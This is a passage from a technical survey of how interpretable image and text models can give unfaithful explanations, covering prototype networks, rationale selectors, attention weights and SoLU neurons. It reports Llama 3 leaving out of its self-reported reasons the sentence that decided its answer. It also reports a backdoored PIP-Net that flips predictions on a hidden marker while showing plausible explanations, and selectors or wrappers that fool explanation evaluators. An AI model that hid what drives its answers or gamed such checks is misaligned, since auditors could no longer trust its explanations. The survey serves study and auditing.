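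Some of the exchanges suggest what the original prototypes detected. One prototype matched black wings with black car doors, and another matched orange parts of birds with orange parts of cars. Colour may have mattered more to these scores than the shape of a body part, though Baniecki and Biecek warn that such interpretations are only guesses about what the model has learned. They conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable and can at most be explained. The exchange alone does not support so strong a conclusion, but the other tests also found matches that depend on things a user cannot see in the displayed patches.

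### Do people see the same matches?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people to rate how similar each image region looked to its prototype. These ratings had no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's scores, and their correlation with ProtoTree's was only 0.06. The experiments had nearly 1,000 participants and also tested explanations that highlight image regions without comparing them to prototypes. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they compared the explanations for four predictions to pick the correct one, they were right about 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

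The participants did not see the names of the species, so they could not rely on prior knowledge of birds. They also saw simplified explanations. For ProtoTree, they saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves, because the full sequence of up to ten had overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Despite their poor results, they would have preferred a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

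*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. Unreliable ratings would lower the correlation, so people and the model may disagree less than the figure of 0.06 suggests. But they wouldn't explain why people did so badly when they only had to choose among four predictions. The paper also argues that the experiment did not reproduce how these models classify, because it separated the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores. Hiding the scores was reasonable for this question, though, since participants who saw them might simply have agreed with the model.

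One picture may not be enough for a person to work out what a prototype represents. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) presents ProtoConcepts, which illustrates each prototype with several patches. In a user study, participants averaged 62.1% accuracy with these explanations and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's. The ProtoPNet result was not significantly better than guessing. More examples help, but a user who sees five brown wings still has to guess whether the match depends on the colour, the feather pattern or something common to all five backgrounds.

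### Repairs

PIP-Net is designed to make the encoder's measure of similarity closer to a person's. The encoder uses no stored vectors and divides each image patch among the prototypes in shares that add up to 1. A prototype's presence score is its highest share anywhere in the image. The final layer multiplies these scores by non-negative weights and adds the results. More than 99% of the weights can be zero, which makes the explanations short.

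Before learning any classes, PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered versions of the same image. The alterations are ones that people would still consider similar. If z′ and z″ are the shares for the same patch in the two versions, the loss is the average of

−log(z′ · z″)

Shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a loss of 0.30, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 1.71. The loss is zero only if the whole patch goes to the same prototype in both versions. A second term requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images. Without this term, a single prototype could match every patch.

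This training makes a match less sensitive to the chosen alterations. If those include compression, it directly addresses failures like the one with JPEG files. It does not directly train the network to judge whether different patches are similar, such as two brown wings from different birds. Nauta and colleagues report that the prototypes correlate with annotated object parts, and conclude that PIP-Net closes the gap between the similarity the encoder computes and the similarity people see.

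Baniecki and Biecek's car exchange cannot be applied to PIP-Net, which has no projection step, but they found other weaknesses. They retrained PIP-Net models to change their answer whenever a small marker appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the explanation close to the original. With one encoder trained on skin lesions, the marker changed 91.0% of predictions, and overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. This required control over training, so it is not evidence about honestly trained models, but it shows that a model can highlight plausible patches while its answer depends on something else.

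PIP-Net is supposed to abstain on unfamiliar images. When tested on bird photographs, PIP-Net models trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays treated about 65% of them as familiar and never abstained.

To limit the influence of pixels outside the box, Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet, which uses local features from earlier encoder layers, where receptive fields are smaller. The approach resembles the small-patch encoders used in concept models.

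| Average receptive field, as share of image | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.7% | 75.3% |
| 52.5% | 79.8% |
| 70.4% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 81.8% |

The version that limited each vector to about a tenth of the image scored 6.5 points lower than the full-image version, though the two also used different encoders. PixPNet draws its maps from the exact receptive fields instead of enlarging the grid. To compare the two methods, Carmichael and colleagues started with random pixels and restored the real ones in the order given by each map. In the most local network, they had to restore 13.0% of the pixels to recover the original similarity with PixPNet's map, and 84.1% with the enlarged one. Part of the improvement therefore comes from drawing the box in the right place, without changing the network.

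PixPNet also simplifies the final layer. It adds up the unweighted similarity scores of a species' own ten prototypes, which reduces the numbers behind each total from 4,000 to ten. The encoder still determines what those scores mean.

When each stored vector is linked to a named concept, the user can test a claim such as "this matches because of the wing colour". Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models partly because labelled concepts leave no projection step to manipulate. However, names do not ensure that the vectors match the right evidence. The small-patch model of Saralajew and colleagues had a stored vector for each named concept, but it usually found wing and tail concepts on the bird's head.

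*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype networks and finds that none of these repairs makes clear what a match means. With ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net, users must still infer which property the patches share. LucidPPN, a later design, shows the role of colour but does not separate shape from texture.

The survey also describes a trade-off in the number of prototypes. A small set is easier for people to inspect, but a larger one lets the network learn more distinct prototypes, and no method determines the best number. Many prototypes are near-duplicates. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues) also identifies this problem in existing methods. Duplicates make removal tests less reliable.

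The field has no standard way to evaluate explanations, and its accuracy figures also need to be interpreted with care. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet used test-set accuracy to guide training, and that none of the successor implementations they examined used a separate validation set. Small differences in accuracy between an original design and its repaired version are therefore weak evidence of how much the repair reduced accuracy.

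## Rationale selectors and input-dependent weights

In a prototype network, an uninterpreted encoder determines which patches count as similar. A rationale model has an uninterpreted selector, which processes the whole input and chooses which parts to pass to the predictor. Other designs keep every part but multiply each by a weight that a network computes from the same input. A person can read the selected words or the weights, but not the computation that produced them.

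### Classifying first and selecting afterwards

In the rationale model of Lei and colleagues, the selector computes a probability for each word and uses these to draw the mask z of ones and zeros that determines which words the predictor receives. If the true rating is y, the mask costs

(predictor's rating − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here λ₁ is the penalty for each selected word, and λ₂ is the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words. Training consists of sampling masks, computing the total loss for each, and making those with lower losses more probable. This loss does not depend on why the predictor got the rating right.

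*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of what this permits. The selector picks a full stop when the answer is "positive" and a comma when it is "negative", so the predictor only has to learn what the two marks stand for. This is label encoding, in which the selector passes on the answer through which parts of the input it picks, regardless of their content.

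The penalties even favour the code. Suppose a genuine rationale of five adjacent words from the middle of a review leads to the same prediction error as a code consisting of a single punctuation mark. The penalties are 5λ₁ + 2λ₂ for the genuine rationale and λ₁ + 2λ₂ for the code. The term meant to keep rationales short therefore gives the code an advantage of 4λ₁.

A reader would notice a rationale that consists of a comma, but might miss a code made of sensible-looking words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which an ordinary network first classifies the whole text. The selector then picks the three most positive words if the result was positive and the three most negative if it was negative. A single network could learn to imitate both steps. Its rationales would look like reasons, even though a classifier that nobody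 had examined had already made the decision from the full text.

Lei and colleagues' results are evidence against a crude code in their model, though they cannot rule out a disguised one. Of the words their better selector chose, 95.1% were in the right sentences for smell and 80.2% for palate. A code that used punctuation from anywhere in the review would not achieve this.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) states that hard selection guarantees what it calls certification of exclusion, meaning that an unselected word contributes nothing to the prediction. This holds for the predictor, which never receives that word. But an unselected word can still change the full model's answer by changing which other words the selector picks.

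### One pixel for ten digits

Label encoding also appears in models that nobody designed to encode labels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together and fixes the number of features the selector may pick. When the selector could pick only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

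The selector can identify a digit by the position of a single pixel, using one position for each of the ten digits, even though the pixel's brightness alone cannot identify the digit. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a position carries up to log₂(784) ≈ 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten equally common digits takes only log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits.

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training rewards this solution. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. The best possible solution then selects at most one feature per input. For example, each class can be assigned a different feature. The selector classifies the input and picks the feature assigned to that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the feature's identity. Since the predictions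 are perfect, selecting more features would only add to the penalty.

A similar argument applies when labels are uncertain, because each selection can stand for a probability. With a yes-or-no label, 784 positions could represent 784 probabilities between 0 and 1, spaced about 0.13 percentage points apart. The predictor could then express uncertainty accurately without using any pixel's brightness.

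The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not reach. INVASE, a related method that penalises the number of selected features instead of fixing it, picked much the same pixels for every digit. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the objective alone that a trained model uses a code, and has to test the model itself.

### Features that determine which others matter

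Joint training can also hide a feature that the prediction depends on, even when the selected features are real evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is informative if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if troponin is normal. A selector can read the troponin value and then show the predictor only the heart imaging or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer from the type of image which rule applies, so selecting troponin as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

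Troponin is a control-flow feature here, one that affects the label only by determining which other features matter. A second lemma states that the best solution of the joint objective leaves such features out, so the doctor sees a relevant image without learning that the troponin blood test determined its relevance.

Jethani and colleagues checked this on three artificial datasets. Each input had eleven random numbers, and the sign of the last one determined which group of the others produced the label. L2X selected this last number, the control-flow feature, for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although every label depended on it. The lemma predicts 0%, but L2X could sometimes select more features than it needed, and INVASE had not fully optimised its objective.

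### EVAL-X and REAL-X

EVAL-X, the evaluator that learns from random masks, estimates how well the selected values themselves predict the label. During its training, a coin flip for each feature determines whether the feature is visible. If r is the random mask, training maximises the average of

log q(y | the features that r leaves visible)

With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, q becomes the true probability of the label given the visible values. An auditor gives EVAL-X the features that a selector picked and compares EVAL-X's accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor.

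REAL-X builds the same principle into the model. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector learns to pick features that help this predictor. The selector therefore cannot teach the predictor a private code. To check that any improvement came from this change, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor jointly. These are the results on handwritten digits:

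| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the values of the selected pixels predict the label only slightly better than guessing, which would score about 10%. The gap of almost 30 points between BASE-X and REAL-X under EVAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes much of the problem, although the methods did not all select the same number of pixels.

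The intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A mask made by coin flips leaves about 392 of the 784 pixels visible and practically never fewer than 300. A selector that picks far fewer gives EVAL-X inputs unlike those it was trained on, so a low score may partly reflect that mismatch. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained on each subset of features, but nobody could repeat that check for every subset of 784 pixels. An auditor can reduce the problem by training the evaluator on random masks that leave about as many pixels visible as the selector picks.

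The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and about half of the patients had one. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% on the same selections. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29.

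On the artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time, but 2.6% to 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant features, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE.

### Encoding as conditional dependence

EVAL-X gives a score but does not define what label encoding is. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a definition. Let v be a set of features, a their values in the current input, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 if the selector picks exactly that set. The selector encodes if, for some selections that actually occur, the label still depends on E_v once the values are known:

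P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

A selector encodes if its choice of features carries information about the label beyond what the values of those features carry. If a selector does not encode, its selection contains all the informative inputs that it used.

Puli and colleagues use a small example to show how this covers control-flow features. Three fair coins, a, b and c, each come up 0 or 1. The label equals a with 90% probability if c is 1, and b with 90% probability if c is 0. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

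Suppose the reader sees a = 1. Based on that value alone, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance that the label is 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the selector shows a only when c is 1, so the actual chance is 0.9. This difference means that the selector encodes, even though every coin it shows is relevant.

Their measure, ENCODE-METER, is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the displayed values. Here it is the entropy of a 70% chance minus the average entropy that remains once E_v is known, or 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 in natural-log units. A second measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple α of this from the EVAL-X score, which is the average log probability of the true label:

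STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in their experiments. For the three coins, the definitions give these scores:

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the selector that shows everything relevant, and Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Below that maximum, however, EVAL-X can rank an encoding selector above one that does not encode, as in the first two rows. STRIPE-X reverses the order of any such pair when α is large enough. The non-encoding selector in this example is still not useful, because c alone carries no information about the label.

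The difference matters because a limit on the number of features can make the maximum unattainable. Puli and colleagues trained REAL-X on images made of four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. REAL-X could select only one patch. For every image in the dataset, it selected the animal picture that supplied the label and omitted the colour, which is a control-flow feature. Training the predictor on random masks prevents arbitrary codes, but it did not prevent this omission under so tight a limit.

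Some other tests do poorly on the same images. ROAR removes the selected features, retrains a classifier on the rest and measures how badly the classifier performs. ROAR gave two of the three encoding selectors the same top score as the selector that showed both the colour and the right animal.

To compute STRIPE-X, the auditor must train a classifier to estimate how likely the selector was to pick a given set of features, both with and without knowledge of the label. The score multiplies any error in the estimated information by α. With α = 20, an error of 0.02 changes the score by 0.4, more than the difference between the first two EVAL-X scores in the table.

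Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, a large language model. Each text described a day and a film with one adjective each, followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to predict the sentiment about the film and to list all the words it had based its prediction on. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest score possible without encoding on this task, so asking for all the relevant words did not prevent encoding.

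### Selections that fool the evaluator

Hsia and colleagues show that a selector can get a high EVAL-X score using only the predicted label. They classified film reviews with an ordinary network, which was 92.5% accurate. From each review, they then picked the words most characteristic of the predicted class, based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. They counted a drop of more than ten points under EVAL-X as detection.

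| Words selected | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X did not detect the code when the code used ten or more words. It reasonably treats a word such as "wonderful" as a sign of a positive review, but the selector left out every word that pointed the other way because it had already determined the label. Zheng and colleagues described this kind of disguised selector.

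Selections of this kind can also make a prediction look more certain than it is. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues prove that a selector without access to the true label cannot, on average, predict that label better than the full input does. It can still exaggerate the predicted class in individual cases. In their example, a patient's records give a 52% chance of death, and a doctor who reads only the passages that support this prediction would miss the findings that lower the risk.

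Keeping the evaluator secret offers limited protection. Hsia and colleagues trained four approximate copies of EVAL-X from different random starting points and used them to choose one word from each review. Given only that word, the copies' majority vote was right for 89.0% of the reviews, and the real EVAL-X was right for 84.0%.

They also inflated two common scores without changing any explanation. Comprehensiveness is the fall in a model's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency is its confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text. They added a wrapper to the model that detected texts with missing words and returned whatever confidence would improve the score. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one method on film reviews, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly highlighted words. The wrapper was designed to manipulate the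 scores, so the result does not suggest that ordinary models' scores are inflated this way. But an auditor has less reason to trust these scores if the developer optimised the model for them.

### Selectors built from pretrained language models

Bad rationales can also result from training that gets stuck. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates this with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. If the selector picks the first sentence and the predictor has learned to use it, the loss is 1. If both have settled on the second, the loss is 2. Switching only the selector would then raise the loss to 10, and switching only the predictor would raise it to 20, so training can remain stuck on the second sentence.

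The cause is the shape of the loss. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the probability of selecting the first sentence. With the best predictor for each probability, the loss follows the lowest of many such lines, which form a curve that bulges upwards. Both ends of the curve can then be local minima, and training may settle at the wrong one.

The proposed remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor during training that receives all the sentences, weighted by their selection probabilities, so it still learns about sentences that the selector rarely picks. Training also penalises the gap between the two predictors' outputs. This helps the selector escape a poor choice but gives little protection against label encoding. If the selector puts all the weight on one position to signal the answer, both predictors receive the same code and the gap is zero.

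A more powerful encoder can make rationales worse. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the GRU, an older and smaller type of text network, with BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text. They measured how well the selected words matched those that people had marked in beer reviews. The F1 score for aroma fell from 41.8 to 32.0 for Lei and colleagues' design and from 52.9 to 38.4 for a newer one.

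Many of the BERT model's correct answers came with meaningless rationales. In 47.7% of the test reviews, the model predicted the right label, but its selection covered at most a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30% punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. When Yuan and colleagues raised the 30% threshold to 50%, the figure was still 12.4%.

They trace this to the way a transformer mixes information between words. After many layers, the vectors for different words are so similar that the selector can hardly distinguish a relevant word from a comma. The mixing can also cause a problem if the predictor receives these vectors instead of the original words. The vector for a comma may already summarize the whole review, in which case the guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing fails even for the predictor.

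As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose PLMR, which uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers, where the vectors are still distinct, as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. PLMR discards irrelevant words in stages, and during training the predictor also learns from the full text. The F1 score for aroma rose from 32.0 to 64.0, and prediction accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.5%.

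This is a large improvement in how sensible the rationales look, but agreement with human markings does not show how the model reached its answer. Yuan and colleagues describe the predictor's input as the masked text, but their pruning layers apply the mask to internal vectors. If the predictor continues from those vectors, the vector for each selected word carries information from words that the mask removed. An auditor can test whether this affects the answer by deleting the unselected words from the original text, rerunning the whole network with the same selection, and comparing the answers.

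Even when the predictor sees only the selected words, a person may not understand why the selector chose them. Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on sentences from film reviews and replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among cases where the predicted sentiment stayed the same, the rationale changed in 33.5% for the more accurate model and 22.6% for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of these changes affected words other than the one replaced.

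Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences in ten examples. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would average 40. They could not work out the selector's rule from its outputs, though ten examples gave them little evidence. A selector can be unstable without using a code, because a synonym can change whether a borderline word is selected.

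### Weights computed from the input

A model can avoid hard selection by giving every feature a weight. In a linear model with fixed weights, f(x) = Σ θᵢxᵢ, a person can read each weight once and apply it to every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the sum but let a neural network compute new weights for each input:

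f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) xᵢ

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow learned concepts hᵢ(x) in place of the raw features xᵢ. The explanation consists of the features or concepts, together with their weights. They say that without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any deep network.

A short calculation confirms this. Take any function g, however complicated, and set

θᵢ(x) = g(x) xᵢ / ‖x‖²

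where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. For any x other than zero, the weighted sum is

Σ θᵢ(x) xᵢ = g(x) Σ xᵢ² / ‖x‖² = g(x)

The form of the model therefore constrains nothing, and the weights can be misleading. Suppose g(x) = 10x₁, so the output ignores x₂, and the input is (1, 2). Then g(x) = 10 and ‖x‖² = 5, which gives weights of 2 and 4 and contributions of 2 and 8. The contributions add up to the output, but the contribution from x₂ makes up 80% of it even though x₂ has no effect.

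Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola address this with a penalty on the difference between the weights and the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature. For raw features, the penalty is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

In the example, the gradient is (10, 0) and the weights are (2, 4), so the penalty is √(8² + 4²), or about 8.9. Weights of (10, 0) would make it zero. With learned concepts, the penalty instead compares ∇f(x) with the gradient implied by the weights and by how each concept changes with the input.

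The penalty makes the weights describe the effects of small changes more accurately, but it does not make the function simple. If the penalty is zero everywhere, then f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, so doubling every feature doubles the output. A ReLU network without biases has this property, and its own gradient can serve as θ(x). The penalty would then be zero wherever the gradient exists, whatever the network's depth. The weights would be correct for each input and constant in a region around it, but a large network could have a huge number of such regions, each with different weights.

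The penalty had little effect on accuracy overall, although too strong a penalty reduced it on some datasets. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On data about criminal reoffending, the model reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for a linear classifier with fixed weights. The model's weights changed less between similar inputs than explanations from separate methods such as LIME and SHAP did.

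Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that the complexity moves to the network that computes the weights, which they mainly rely on for the model's power. For a set of small colour photographs, that network has five convolutional layers, while the one that computes the concepts has two. Given a handful of concepts and weights, a reader can check the sum and predict the effect of a small change, but cannot tell why the input received those weights. When the concepts are learned, the reader must also infer what each one means from the training images that activate it most.

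Jethani and colleagues raise a concern about explanation methods in which a network outputs the weights of a linear model for each input. The network can encode the answer in those weights, just as a selector can encode it in its choice of pixels.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention is the most common form of input-dependent weighting. In the text classifiers at the centre of the dispute, a network computes a vector hₜ for each word. An attention layer then gives the words positive weights αₜ that sum to 1, and the final layer receives the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. Developers often display the weights as a heat map over the text and treat the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

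Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mainly studied models with a BiLSTM encoder, which reads the text in both directions before the attention layer, so each hₜ can contain information from the whole text. They argued that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

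They compared the ranking of the attention weights with that of the gradients, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the comparison with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

| Task | BiLSTM encoder | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
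| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The weights agree much better with the gradients when each vector represents only its own word. This suggests that the encoder causes much of the disagreement, since a weight on the word "waste" is a weight on a vector that may summarise the whole review. Gradients are imperfect measures of importance, but noise in them alone is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. When Jain and Wallace removed words one at a time and recorded how the output changed, the gradients agreed with these changes more closely than the attention weights did, by more than 0.2 on average.

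"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction when the rest of the model was kept fixed. For one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and predicted a score of 0.01. Very different weights, with the emphasis on "was", gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

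Such results are unsurprising when the encoder has mixed the words thoroughly. If every hₜ were the same vector h, any weights that add up to 1 would give Σ αₜh = h, so the heat map could show any pattern. Differences in vector length can also make the weights misleading. For example, a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 40 contributes more than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputes the conclusion, arguing that experimenters cannot treat attention weights as independent settings because the model learned them together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which made alternatives much easier to find, and they did not show that any trained model would produce those weights. They also did not measure how much attention normally varies between models, so it is unclear how unusual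 their alternatives were. The paper adds that an explanation need not be the only one, so two different heat maps might both be legitimate accounts of a prediction.

Training a complete second model answers the objection about separate searches. Its loss rewards predictions close to the original model's and attention weights far from the original ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used this method to obtain alternative attention distributions for text classification. The method did not produce different distributions when applied to question answering or to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

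Attention weights therefore seem more constrained on some tasks than on others. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test also suggests this, since *Attention is not not Explanation* notes that the outputs on questions about news articles were hard to manipulate by randomly permuting the weights. But the correlation with gradients was only 0.20 on that task, so weights that are hard to replace can still be poor guides to the importance of individual words. Failing to find an alternative model is also limited evidence, because another training method might find one.

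To check whether a heat map describes the words themselves, an auditor can replace the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, retrain the model and compare the accuracy. Jain and Wallace found comparable accuracy on the classification tasks but much worse results on question answering. A designer could therefore stop the encoder from mixing information across words in classification with little loss of accuracy, but in question answering the mixing contributed to the accuracy, and the attention weights do not show what it did.

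## Normalization layers that restore suppressed features

Users can see attention weights and the weights of self-explaining networks, which the network computes from its input. LayerNorm's scaling factor also depends on the input, but explanations rarely show it. In the readable-neuron design of Elhage and colleagues, this factor enlarges values that the design had made small, after people have already read them.

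### How SoLU favours single neurons

In most transformers, the function applied to a neuron depends only on that neuron's own value. A common choice, GeLU, is close to x · σ(1.7x), where σ is the sigmoid. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer, and called the result a softmax linear unit:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

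SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share. The shares add up to 1, so a neuron can have a large share only if the others have small ones.

In a layer of eight neurons, a feature spread over four of them might be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Each active neuron's value is multiplied by its share, e/(4e + 4) or 0.18, so the length of the vector (the square root of the sum of squares) falls from 2 to 0.37. A feature held by one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), gets a share of 0.89, and its length falls from 4 to 3.55. Its greater initial length explains only part of this difference, because (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) starts at the same length as the spread feature and still comes out at 1.03.

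SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then removed this loss by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. At every size they trained, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the new models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

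### How LayerNorm undoes the suppression

Write S for the sum Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), which is the same for every neuron in the layer. Then SoLU(x) = x · exp(x) / S. Multiplying a vector v by a positive number α multiplies its mean and its standard deviation by α as well, so α cancels:

LN(αv) = (αv − α · mean of v) / (α · standard deviation of v) = LN(v)

Setting α = 1/S gives

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

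The softmax denominator therefore has no effect on the model's later computation. It changes the activations that people read, but a model that used x · exp(x) instead would give the same answers. That function still favours large values, since it turns 4 into 218 and 1 into 2.7. LayerNorm cancels only the shrinking of the whole vector that happens when no neuron stands out.

| Before SoLU | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
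|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.18 four times, 0 four times | 0.37 | 1 four times, −1 four times | 2.83 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.55 once, 0 seven times | 3.55 | 2.65 once, −0.38 seven times | 2.83 |

Both vectors end with a length of √8, or 2.83, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared value 1. (The exception is a vector whose values are all equal, which becomes zero when the mean is subtracted.) Someone looking for activations around 3 would ignore 0.18, but the next layer receives the spread feature at full size.

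LayerNorm restores less of a spread feature when another neuron in the same layer is strongly active. Suppose the inputs to SoLU are (1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 0, 0, 0), with the spread feature held by the first four neurons. After SoLU and LayerNorm, the gap between those four neurons and the silent ones is only 0.04. It would be 2 if the fifth neuron were also silent. Elhage and colleagues suggest that features fall into two tiers, in which features held by single neurons dominate whenever they are present and spread features have a large effect only when no single-neuron feature is present.

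The identity ignores a small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With eight neurons, a typical constant of 0.00001 makes no visible difference. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, half at 1 and half at 0, SoLU reduces the active values to 0.00036, and the same constant would shrink LayerNorm's output to about 6% of what it would be without the constant. An auditor should therefore use the model's actual constant and width. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues applied both steps to blocks of neurons, so the relevant width is the block's.

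### What the ratings measured

The blinded ratings covered five model sizes, with 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart. Some of the researchers rated the neurons. They spent one or two minutes on each, looking at about 20 passages containing the words that activated it most strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of those activations.

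The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or from roughly 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

"Softmax Linear Units" also reports ratings of 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. The share rated readable was about halfway between those for the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so LayerNorm may account for some of the gain in readability. With only 60 neurons, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which is too wide to estimate how much.

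To see what happens after the extra LayerNorm, one of the researchers examined a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He classified about a thousand examples, with weak to strong activations, by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. LayerNorm can produce this pattern because it enlarges a weak value most when the rest of the layer is also weak, which is when a feature spread across neurons would be the main thing present. The test was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, though Elhage and colleagues had the same impression of others.

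They later became more pessimistic about the ratings. Strong activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active, and further experiments made them doubt that this predicts its meaning in general. They consider the measure a particularly poor guide to designs that, like SoLU, try to give strong activations a single meaning. The ratings are therefore good evidence about strong activations but weak evidence about the layer as a whole.

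Some of the neurons have a clear role in the computation. In a one-layer model, a neuron's weights show almost directly how it affects the output. One neuron fires on text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and makes random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely.

### Hidden features or easier training

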